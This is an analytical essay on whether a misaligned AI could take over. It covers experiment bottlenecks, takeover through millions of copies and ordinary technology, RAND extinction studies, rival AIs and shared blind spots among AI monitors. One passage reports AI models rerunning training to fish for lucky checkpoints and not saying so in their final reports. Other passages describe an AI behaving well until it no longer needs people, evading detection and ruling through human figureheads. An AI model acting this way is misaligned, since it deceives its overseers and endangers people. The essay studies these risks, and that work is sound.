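"Thinkism" is Kevin Kelly's word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used it as the title of a 2008 essay in The Technium, which responds to a scenario much like Yudkowsky's. In that scenario, a new superintelligence solves protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins from a dozen laboratories and has its first nanodevice about two days later. Kelly thinks machines will probably become smarter than people, but he doesn't think much would happen the next day.

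Ageing is one of his main examples. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every published paper, because scientists haven't yet made many of the necessary observations, and the processes inside cells take time. In physics, even researchers a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but someone would have to check the simulation against living cells, which would still run at their normal speed.

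Kelly makes a good case against a transformation within days. But he also tells readers that they needn't worry about one in their lifetimes, and he doesn't estimate how many experiments would be needed to make it take that long. A transformation that took five years would be consistent with his argument against days, but most readers would live to see it.

Critics of the nanomachine scenario contrast designing molecular machines with designing circuit boards. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, because manufacturers have already measured how its parts behave. Nobody sells such parts for molecular machines, so a designer would have to make candidates for each part and test them. The results can be surprising. For example, CBN's carbon-placing tool worked well on silicon covered with hydrogen but failed almost half the time on bare silicon.

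The alternative to experiments is to simulate the parts, since physicists know the laws that govern atoms. Exact calculations are far too slow for anything large, so chemists use approximations. The most common is density functional theory, whose computing time in its standard form grows with the cube of the number of atoms. Simulating a machine of 50 billion atoms this way would take about 10²⁶ times as much computing as simulating a molecule of 100.

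Nobody would need to simulate the whole machine that way, though. Chip designers model a single transistor in detail, then treat it as a simple component when they design a circuit with billions of them. A superintelligence could do the same with molecular parts and check its approximations against slower, more accurate ones and against published measurements. It would then need experiments mainly to confirm that each kind of part behaves as calculated, though nobody knows how often the results would be surprising.

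Yudkowsky compares such doubts to the ones that AlphaFold 2 overcame, but AlphaFold 2 learned from half a century of protein measurements, and almost no comparable measurements exist for diamond machines.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The AI has no body, but it can order materials, control laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run. He repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

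Amodei borrows an idea from economics to ask what would hold a project back when intelligence is plentiful. An air force needs both pilots and planes, so hiring more pilots achieves little once it has run out of planes. He lists five factors that could limit a project in a similar way: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Most of these limits can loosen with time. A superintelligence short of data on particles could help build a bigger collider, and a biologist might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

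Amodei thinks these factors leave plenty of room for intelligence to speed up biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. Many of these discoveries could have come much sooner. Researchers had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that better thinkers would find such tools at least ten times faster, and he expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

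Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in that time, yet very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year. These views are compatible, even though the first implies at least as fast an average pace as the second, because he thinks that many lines of research could run side by side while each would still need some minimum number of experiments in sequence. Similarly, a brewery can deliver a thousand barrels a week even if each barrel takes a month to brew. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on how soon one particular technology arrives, so the time needed for that technology's experiments matters more to it than the overall pace of research.

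In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), an economist who agrees with much of Amodei's essay expects slower progress, because he thinks legal and institutional constraints will slow it more than Amodei expects. That seems plausible for medicine. But a misaligned AI building a machine for its own purposes would not apply for approval, and Amodei says he assumes an AI that respects such limits. The other limiting factors he lists would slow any AI, whatever its goals.

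### Why faster thinking soon stops helping

Suppose that thinking takes up a share f of a project's time, and that thought becomes s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law in computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process saves at most the time that part took. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The trip takes two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

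Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that s could be at least 10,000 for a superintelligence. They offer this figure as an illustration of what is physically possible, not as a measurement of any real system. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, explains that transistors are at least ten million times faster than neurons, so the figure allows a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neuron firing.

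Suppose a project would take human researchers ten years, with six years of thinking and four of testing. At 10,000 times the speed, the thinking takes about five hours, but the testing still takes four years, so f = 0.6 gives a speed-up of 2.5. A mind only ten times faster than a person would achieve a speed-up of 2.2, and one a million times faster would still achieve only 2.5. The speed-up therefore depends little on whether Amodei or Yudkowsky is right about the speed of thought.

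Some projects would gain even less from faster design. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it eleven months later. An infinitely fast designer would have saved two days, though the quick design relied on many years of earlier research. Amodei thinks approval could have taken about two months, which would have saved far more time.

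### How much testing could shrink

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that thinking faster isn't enough. They dispute the assumption that tests would take as long as before. If the testing also becomes t times shorter, the formula is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f)/t + f/s)

and the same ten-year project looks like this:

| Testing time cut by a factor of | Length of the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 4 years | 2.5 |
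| 10 | 5 months | 25 |
| 100 | 15 days | 250 |
| 1,000 | 40 hours | 2,200 |

Until testing is very short, cutting it tenfold makes the whole project almost ten times faster. Kelly in effect claims that t stays close to one, while Yudkowsky's scenario requires t to be large. The formula isn't enough to determine which of them is right, because t depends on the technology and on what people already know about it.

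Testing time is the number of successive rounds multiplied by the length of each round. Four years could be 48 rounds of a month each. A better designer who needed only 12 rounds, and could finish each in 12 days, would be done in 144 days. That is roughly the tenfold cut in the table, and neither improvement is extraordinary by itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could reduce the number of rounds by noticing that old observations already contain the answer, or by running one complicated test whose results only a very fast thinker could untangle. It could shorten the rounds by looking for a quicker test that is just as reliable, or by building better equipment. One of their examples is a single bacterium that makes every drug the AI wants to try, so that a laboratory has to fill only one order. But such a bacterium would also be a new technology that someone would have to test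 before relying on it.

Running tests in parallel can help a great deal, up to a point. Suppose a design has five unknown settings, each with ten possible values, and the experimenter can recognise the right value of one setting only after setting the earlier ones correctly. Finding the values in order takes five rounds of ten tests each. Testing every combination at once takes one round but 100,000 tests. With 20 settings, that single round would need 10²⁰ tests, more than any laboratory could run.

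Better reasoning can greatly reduce those numbers. If the designer could narrow each of the 20 settings to two likely values, about a million combinations would remain. That is a lot, but robots could plausibly test that many using tiny samples. Intelligence and parallel testing are therefore more useful together than either is alone. The hard cases have many interdependent unknowns that theory does little to narrow.

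A designer can also skip a test by preparing for every likely result. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the first GPS satellites, which engineers built to work with or without Einstein's correction for the rate at which clocks run in orbit. On a test satellite launched in 1977, the engineers left the correction off for about 20 days. The clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, close to the predicted 446.5, so they switched the correction on. This approach works well when there are two known possibilities, but it doesn't help with one that nobody has thought of.

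Einstein's theory is also their main example of how little testing a good thinker may need. They note that eight years passed before astronomers tested general relativity on new data, by photographing stars near the eclipsed Sun in 1919. They add that careful physicists didn't need to wait, because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. The dates are a little unfair to the astronomers, because a German expedition set out in 1914 to check a prediction Einstein had published in 1911, but Russia detained its members when war broke out. The 1911 prediction gave only half the correct bending of starlight, and Einstein corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, without eclipse data.

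This is even better evidence for the power of thought than Yudkowsky and Soares's version. But Einstein only had to describe gravity, not build anything, and his theory came down to a few equations. A molecular factory would have thousands of parts, each of which could go wrong in its own way.

The Human Genome Project, which did have to build things, is a more mixed example. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. Researchers kept improving their equipment, mapped most of the genome in the last two years, and finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as an example of intelligent people attacking a bottleneck, and they are right about the final stretch. But the project as a whole went only about 1.15 times as fast as planned. Laboratories can now sequence a person's genome in less than a day, but engineers spent many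 more years developing the machines that do it.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that physical tests would take some time but probably wouldn't hinder a superintelligence much. Their examples show that t can be well above one, but not that it would be in the hundreds for a kind of machine nobody has built.

Economists have a more general version of the formula, which makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies it to AI research, with labour and computing power as the two inputs. For thinking and testing, it becomes

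speed-up = ((1 − f) × t^ρ + f × s^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is −1, this is exactly the bottleneck formula, and no amount of thought can push the speed-up past 2.5 if f is 0.6 and testing stays the same. With ρ at −0.5, thinking 10,000 times faster gives a speed-up of 6. At −0.2 it gives 34, and as ρ approaches zero the figure reaches about 250. Modest differences in how well thought can stand in for testing produce enormous differences in the result, and no one has measured ρ for molecular machinery.

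### Experiments that AI has run so far

AI systems already direct some laboratory work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins using molecular machinery extracted from living cells. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients, and the best of them made protein at a cost 40 per cent below the previous record. People still had to handle the ingredients and improve some of the procedures.

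Six rounds averaging 6,000 tests each is the kind of search Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, with few rounds and many tests in each. But GPT-5 was adjusting a recipe that already worked, and it had a clear score for every attempt, the cost of the protein. Someone trying to build the first working version of a machine may get the same uninformative score of zero thousands of times in a row.

Fast experiments also help only if someone reads the results correctly. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that their robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the data concluded that none of the 41 was a new material, largely because the software had misidentified disordered forms of known compounds as new ones. Equipment also breaks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test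 called SciResearch-Eval in which only a couple of the strongest AI models were sceptical enough of their own results to cope with unexpected instrument faults.

AI research should be the easiest science to automate, because its experiments run on computers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers wanted to see whether the models could match a recent human invention that the models had never read about, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours on an AI chip for its experiments, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

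On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models wasted part of their budgets by repeating nearly identical training runs until one run scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Neither model explained this properly in its final report. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also failed to match the human method, even though they had probably encountered it during training.

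The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI. Researchers publish ideas that worked, and Epoch chose one of these, so the two models were compared with a human idea that had succeeded where many others failed. The comparison also covers only one task. But the models had quick experiments and a clear score, and their main weakness was poor judgement about what to try and what the results meant. A superintelligence would presumably not share that weakness, so the test is better evidence of how far current AI is from superintelligence than of how many experiments a superintelligence would need.

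A related experiment offers some support for Yudkowsky and Soares. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, let several models run their own training experiments without internet access. It found that the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them, and how they interpreted noisy results. The better models evidently got more out of their experiments. But none of them produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published techniques.

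People and models work together inside the AI companies, and progress there seems to have accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a report on Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

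The bottleneck formula is a reason for caution about that last finding. With f = 0.6, thinking six times faster doubles the pace, and even infinitely fast thinking could add only another 25 per cent. A project's speed can therefore double shortly before it reaches its limit. Genewein and colleagues write that nobody knows when obstacles like this would start to slow the automation of AI research.

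### If development took years

If Yudkowsky is right that others would catch up with the first dangerous system within two years, they would probably do so before a superintelligence finished its machines if the work took longer than that. In the ten-year example, the superintelligence would only need to cut testing in half to be ready in two years. If the same project would have taken people fifty years, including twenty years of testing, it would need to cut testing to a tenth. No one has made even a simple diamond part in the forty years since Drexler's first book, which makes the longer estimate more plausible, although few people have worked on the problem.

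For as long as the tests lasted, the system would also depend on people. Somebody would have to supply the laboratories, repair the instruments and keep the electricity on, unless it had already replaced them with robots. Critics of the nanomachine scenario think this could delay a dangerous system by years if its operators wanted to delay it, and that they could study and improve the system in the meantime. (Whether it could take power in the meantime with ordinary technology is a separate question.)

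A delay helps only if people notice what the AI is doing. The critics argue that an AI could not easily disguise the work, because unrelated experiments would teach it very little about nanomachines. Few laboratories can place single atoms, so governments could monitor most of them. Biology would be much harder to monitor, because many laboratories fill orders for proteins and DNA, and a plan that began with proteins could look like ordinary drug research for a long time.

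A misaligned goal would be harder to notice than a strange machine. A system that needed human laboratories would have good reason to be helpful and honest until it no longer needed them, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that its goals were safe. It would also depend less on people as companies built more laboratories like Ginkgo's, where robots do most of the work and an AI decides what to try next.

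## Takeover with ordinary technology, with and without rivals

An AI that needed years to develop new machines might meanwhile take power using things that already exist, such as computers, money, robots and government weapons. If that could work, the argument would hold even if nanotechnology turned out to be slow or impossible. The AI might not need to be superintelligent either.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

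Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, makes this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He leaves aside why AI systems might turn against people and asks only whether they would win. He imagines an AI with roughly human abilities and no body that can do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer.

Training such a system would take far more computing power than running one copy of it. Once the training was over, its developer could use the same computers to run copies, and the number it could run for a year would be

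copies = calculations used in training / calculations one copy makes in a year

If training takes 10³⁰ calculations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, the computing power used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. These round numbers are illustrative, but Karnofsky also arrives at several hundred million, using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

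The argument would mostly hold even if the estimate were badly wrong. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would still be more than 30 million of them. Karnofsky's weaker assumption is that the copies would all work together against people. If they were divided, they would be much less dangerous.

People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky thinks this would hinder the AIs but wouldn't stop them, because they could recruit human allies to rent property and computers for them, or pretend to be doing their normal work. With enough money, allies and military strength, they could make governments hesitate to attack them, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries today. He expects some warning signs, but notes that in civil wars people often go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning.

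Such a plan looks most fragile early on. Until the AIs had computers that nobody could switch off, being discovered once might ruin the plan, and hundreds of millions of them would have to keep it secret. A human conspiracy of that size would fail at once because somebody would talk. Copies of one model might keep the secret more reliably, since whatever made one copy keep quiet would probably make the others do so too.

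### Power stations and chip factories

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. Killing everyone is harder for the AI to survive than enslaving or containing them. Alexey Turchin, who studies extinction risks, argues that an AI still running on the ordinary power grid would soon lose its electricity if it killed the people who operate the grid. To outlive humanity, it would first need robots that could keep its power and chips running.

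Turchin thinks nanotechnology features so heavily in the argument because self-copying machines could provide that independence quickly and in secret. He therefore imagines a world where nanotechnology doesn't work and no AI is vastly more intelligent than people. In that world, an AI could take over one country through human figureheads, build a robot-run economy, and only then attack everyone else. He guesses that building the economy might take about a year, and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. Other countries might notice the economy and bomb it before it was finished.

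A year seems optimistic, because a single advanced chip factory usually takes longer than that to build, even with suppliers all over the world. But an AI might not need industry as it exists today. Companies choose methods that make chips cheaply in enormous numbers. An AI that didn't need to sell chips could use much slower and simpler equipment, such as machines that draw each circuit with a beam of electrons.

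It could also run for a while on equipment people left behind. Rooftop solar panels last 25 to 30 years. If a tenth of the world's AI chips failed every year, half would still work after six and a half years. The AI could therefore attack before it was self-sufficient, as long as it became so before its stocks ran out. Its chances would depend heavily on the robots it started with. A lone robot that built a second one from salvaged car parts would probably produce a clumsier machine and wear itself down considerably, while a thousand factory robots with spare parts would have much better prospects.

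### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, explains their method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or changes to the climate, but did not ask whether it would try.

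The team found no plausible way to cause extinction with the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, an attacker using disease would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million, including those in communities that had cut themselves off, but the team could not rule this out.

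The climate scenario involves greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that this scenario is "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The researchers were less sure what an AI would contribute to it.

They concluded that an AI would need to meet four conditions, and that its attempt would fail if it missed any of them:

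- It would have to make human extinction its objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and avoid detection for long enough.
- It would have to keep working without people to maintain it.

The last condition is Turchin's. The first is more doubtful as a general rule. MIRI worries that an AI's industry might overheat the planet, which would require only that the AI not care what happens to people. An AI that could build industry on that scale would also have many options that RAND did not examine. RAND's study is also less reassuring than Vermeer's article, in which he calls extinction by AI very hard but "not absurd". The team tested a hypothesis, and one of the three scenarios may have refuted it.

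The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for public awareness of existential risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors rarely need to kill everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million people. An AI that gained control this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

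The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy. The Dutch had already been fighting a much stronger army for days, and the Soviet Union fought on after losing tens of millions of people. People also surrender because they expect to live, so they would have little reason to give in if they knew that an AI meant to kill them all eventually. But the objection is still correct that control could require far fewer deaths than extinction, and RAND measured only the number needed for extinction.

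### The state of the dependence in 2026

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduces it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, meaning one that turns images and instructions into movements. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model kept track of the job, and together they succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

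Google DeepMind calls this a proof of concept and has not published the number of attempts or the speed. A success rate of 96 per cent is good for sorting brackets, where a person can pick up whatever the robot drops. If a repair took 50 steps and a robot had a 96 per cent chance of getting each step right, it would finish without a mistake only 13 per cent of the time. Robots that notice their mistakes and try again would do much better, but some mistakes in a power station destroy the equipment needed for another attempt.

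General-purpose language models can control robots too, though less reliably. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

Chips are a bigger obstacle than manual labour. The most advanced ones come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which rely on lithography machines from a single Dutch company. That company buys its mirrors, lasers and other parts from hundreds of suppliers. People do skilled work at every stage. They also run the power stations, deliver the fuel, and replace failed parts in the data centres. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A few rooftop solar panels could not power it, although an AI that needed only a small part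 of its former computing power could run on much less electricity.

No AI could survive for long without people today. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that current systems cannot make humanity lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown, none of which requires a robot or a chip factory.

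### Ruling people it still needs

An AI that depends on people has a strong reason to keep them alive, but it doesn't need to obey them. Rulers have long depended on farmers and soldiers without taking orders from them. An AI could pay people, threaten them, or give orders through officials who seemed to be in charge. Police officers already arrest people because a computer lists a warrant, so an AI that controlled the list could have people arrested without using robots.

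Such an AI could then have people build the robots and factories that would replace them. Their work would keep them safe only until it was finished. The AI's dependence on people would therefore delay extinction, perhaps by decades, and give them a chance to correct the fault. They could shut the AI down by refusing to run the power stations, but only if enough of them understood what was happening and acted together.

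A takeover might happen without a conspiracy. Machines could come to run most of the economy because companies wanted to buy robots that did a job more cheaply and customers wanted to buy what the robots made. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), another RAND paper, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of an attacker, such as a hostile state or a rogue AI.

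Developers test for attacks on robots. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind released hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as normal requests, and its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier robotics model. If each new disguise had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker would still have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts. The test also measures resistance to outsiders who try to trick a well-behaved model, so a high score offers no protection if the model controlling the robot is itself misaligned.

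### Whether one project could outrun the world

So far, people have been the faulty AI's only serious opponents. If many developers had systems of similar strength, the other systems might stop it, and the rivals premise would fail. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) debate how likely that is in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection of their blog posts, mostly from 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very rapidly.

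The economist Robin Hanson asks readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to develop a set of tools in secret, using each to improve the others, until it can take over most of the world's industries. Few investors would believe such a plan. The closest real example Hanson can find is Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s, partly to make its own work more productive. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community rather than one team.

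Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. If a tool accounts for 5 per cent of a team's performance, making it 50 per cent better improves the team by only 2.5 per cent. If it accounts for half, the same improvement yields a 25 per cent gain, which is much more likely to lead to further improvements. A better text editor does little for the thinking behind the text, but an AI that improved its own thinking would be improving the ability it uses to make further improvements.

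Suppose that every round of improvement makes possible another round k times as large. If k is below one, the total gain, measured in units of the first round, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

With k = 0.5 the total is 2, and with k = 0.9 it is 10. At k = 1 or more, the total grows without limit until something else stops it. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a k of only 1.0006 can double the output in a tenth of a second. Hanson points out that economies are full of such feedback loops and still grow fairly steadily, because people make the easiest improvements first, which lowers k.

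Hanson also argues from history that the first to adopt a major innovation have gained a smaller advantage with each new one. Humans displaced all their closest relatives. Farmers displaced hunters only partly, and in Europe the invading groups contributed perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the later population, because the locals learned to farm. Western Europe started the Industrial Revolution, but its share of the world's population fell from about 18 per cent in 1500 to 4 per cent in the 2000s. Hanson estimates that western Europeans increased their share by a factor of less than 2.5, even counting descendants elsewhere. He attributes the shrinking advantage mainly to information now leaking more easily and trading partners sharing in one another's gains. He thought the most likely case was computer copies of human brains, in which he could not see the leading project being much more than a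 year ahead.

Population understates Europe's advantage. Hanson acknowledges that Europeans gained more in income. Their modest lead also let them conquer much of the world, and the eventual spread of steam engines did little to compensate the people they conquered.

Developments since 2008 have supported Hanson on leaks. Today's leading models have much in common, whereas Yudkowsky expected AI projects to use such different designs that they could hardly share improvements. Rival companies also often reach the same results at nearly the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with 3-SAT and the permanent. Yudkowsky also wrote that it would count somewhat against him if researchers, rather than the AI itself, pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability. That fairly describes how language models have developed.

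Yudkowsky's view of how general AI would be has held up better. He doubted that an AI could replace a person in one demanding job, such as biological research, without being able to learn many others. He understood Hanson to expect many specialised AIs that would match people only collectively. A single model now writes software, proves theorems and controls a simulated robot.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how the alignment researcher Paul Christiano took up Hanson's side of the dispute. Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, up from roughly 3 per cent now, so even his gradual takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

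### What a six-month lead is worth

If two developers improve at the same exponential rate and one is ahead, the leader's advantage at any moment is

advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

A lead of six months could therefore mean very different things:

| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.4 times |
| Three months | 4 times |
| One month | 64 times |
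| One week | About 67 million times |

Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree on the length of the lead and still disagree about whether it was decisive, because its effect depends on the growth rate. Over six months, doubling every three months produces a fourfold increase, while doubling every week produces an increase of about 67 million times (2²⁶).

A fourfold advantage in capability can matter a great deal between two opponents. But if nine rivals were each a quarter as capable as the leader and pooled their efforts, they would have more than twice its capability. If the leader were 67 million times as capable as each rival, no realistic number of rivals would be enough to match it.

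The bottom row of the table requires 26 weekly doublings in a row, and any need for new chips or physical experiments would probably interrupt them. The formula also assumes that rivals learn nothing from the leader, but they might hire its staff, copy its methods or steal the model. "Capability" here means something like the amount of research a system can do. A developer that could think 67 million times as much would still start with the same number of factories and robots as before. It would need time to turn thought into physical power, and its rivals would also be improving during that time.

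### Other AIs as a defence

Defenders would have some advantages over a faulty AI. They would own most of the computers, could work openly, and could use their own AIs to find security flaws before the attacker did. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses RAND researchers who hope to design safeguards that would protect critical infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Such safeguards would also work against an obedient AI controlled by a dictator or a criminal, a threat that aligning one's own AI would not remove.

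Present defences are far from that standard. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four exercises in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a huge cyberattack. After a week of game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computers. Many participants thought the country would lack the means to respond, and that an effective response might be almost impossible by then. They wanted faster ways to identify an attacker, backup communications, and a plan written in advance. The organisers had decided beforehand how widely the agents would spread, so the exercises are evidence about preparation but not about how likely such an attack is.

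Other RAND researchers have considered stopping a rogue AI by sending a second AI to hunt it down, shutting down parts of the internet, or using a nuclear explosion to knock out electronics. They found that each method might fail and could itself do serious damage. Using a second AI also requires one that people can trust more than the one they are trying to destroy.

Yudkowsky's main reply to the idea of a balance of power is that the AIs might settle their differences without humans. Suppose two AIs want the same resources, the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over them, and the war would destroy 30 per cent of them. Fighting would give the AIs an expected 42 and 28 per cent of the original total, so both would do better by splitting everything 60 to 40. If humans had no chance of winning the war, they would have nothing to bargain with, and neither AI would gain by offering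 them a share.

Trade might not save humans either. The economic principle of comparative advantage implies that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade. Yudkowsky answers that this ignores the cost of training people, supervising them and checking their work. If somebody's work were worth $20 an hour to an AI but checking it cost $30, the AI would not hire them.

States often fight despite the losses because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky suggests that superintelligences could solve this problem by reasoning about each other's code, which people could not do reliably. That may be true of some future systems, but today's models consist of billions of numbers that even their makers only partly understand. An AI that could hide its plans from people might also be able to hide them from another AI, which would give the two good reason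 to remain suspicious of each other.

Yudkowsky's reply also assumes that none of the AIs cares about people. If one of ten equally strong systems did, it could insist on a tenth of the resources and use them to keep humanity alive. A single error in another system would then no longer be enough to cause extinction. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether all ten would go wrong together.

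### Errors that AIs have in common

Copies of a model contain the same numbers, so they share any fault that training introduced. They can still behave differently because they receive different instructions and usually choose their words partly at random. A second copy can therefore catch a careless mistake by the first, but it is much less likely to object to a goal they share.

Models from different companies can share faults too. Their makers train them on much of the same internet text, use similar methods, and sometimes train one model on the output of another. If raters tend to reward answers that sound confident, whether or not they are right, every company that relies on their ratings will teach its models the same bad habit. Vermeer and colleagues think an attacker might also exploit a flaw that many robots share, and so attack a large and varied population of them at once.

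A little sharing does a lot of damage. Suppose five AI guards watch for attacks by a faulty system, and each misses 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same attack with a probability of

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If they always make the same mistakes, the probability is one in ten. Now suppose they share a blind spot that covers only 2 per cent of attacks, and that their other mistakes are independent. All five then miss about one attack in 50, which is 2,000 times worse than the first figure, even though each guard is as good as before. An intelligent attacker would do better still by looking for the blind spot.

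Adding five more guards of the same kind would leave the figure at about one in 50. Adding one human inspector who misses half of all attacks, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to one in 100.

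## A goal that leaves one thing out

A blind spot that all the guards share matters only if there is a faulty system to guard against. According to the goal premise, one mistake in design or goals can be enough to produce such a system. One easy mistake is to give a machine a goal that covers most of what people want but leaves something out.

### Bottles and boredom

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum production. The owner could go bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the nation.

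Wiener warned that if a machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that people can't intervene in time, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". This applies even if the machine is faster than its owner but no cleverer. The factory's owner suffers fairly little harm because the factory can do nothing except spend the owner's money on making bottles.

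In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky made the much stronger claim that losing just one dimension of value could leave the future worthless. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, our dislike of repetition. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had really done either.

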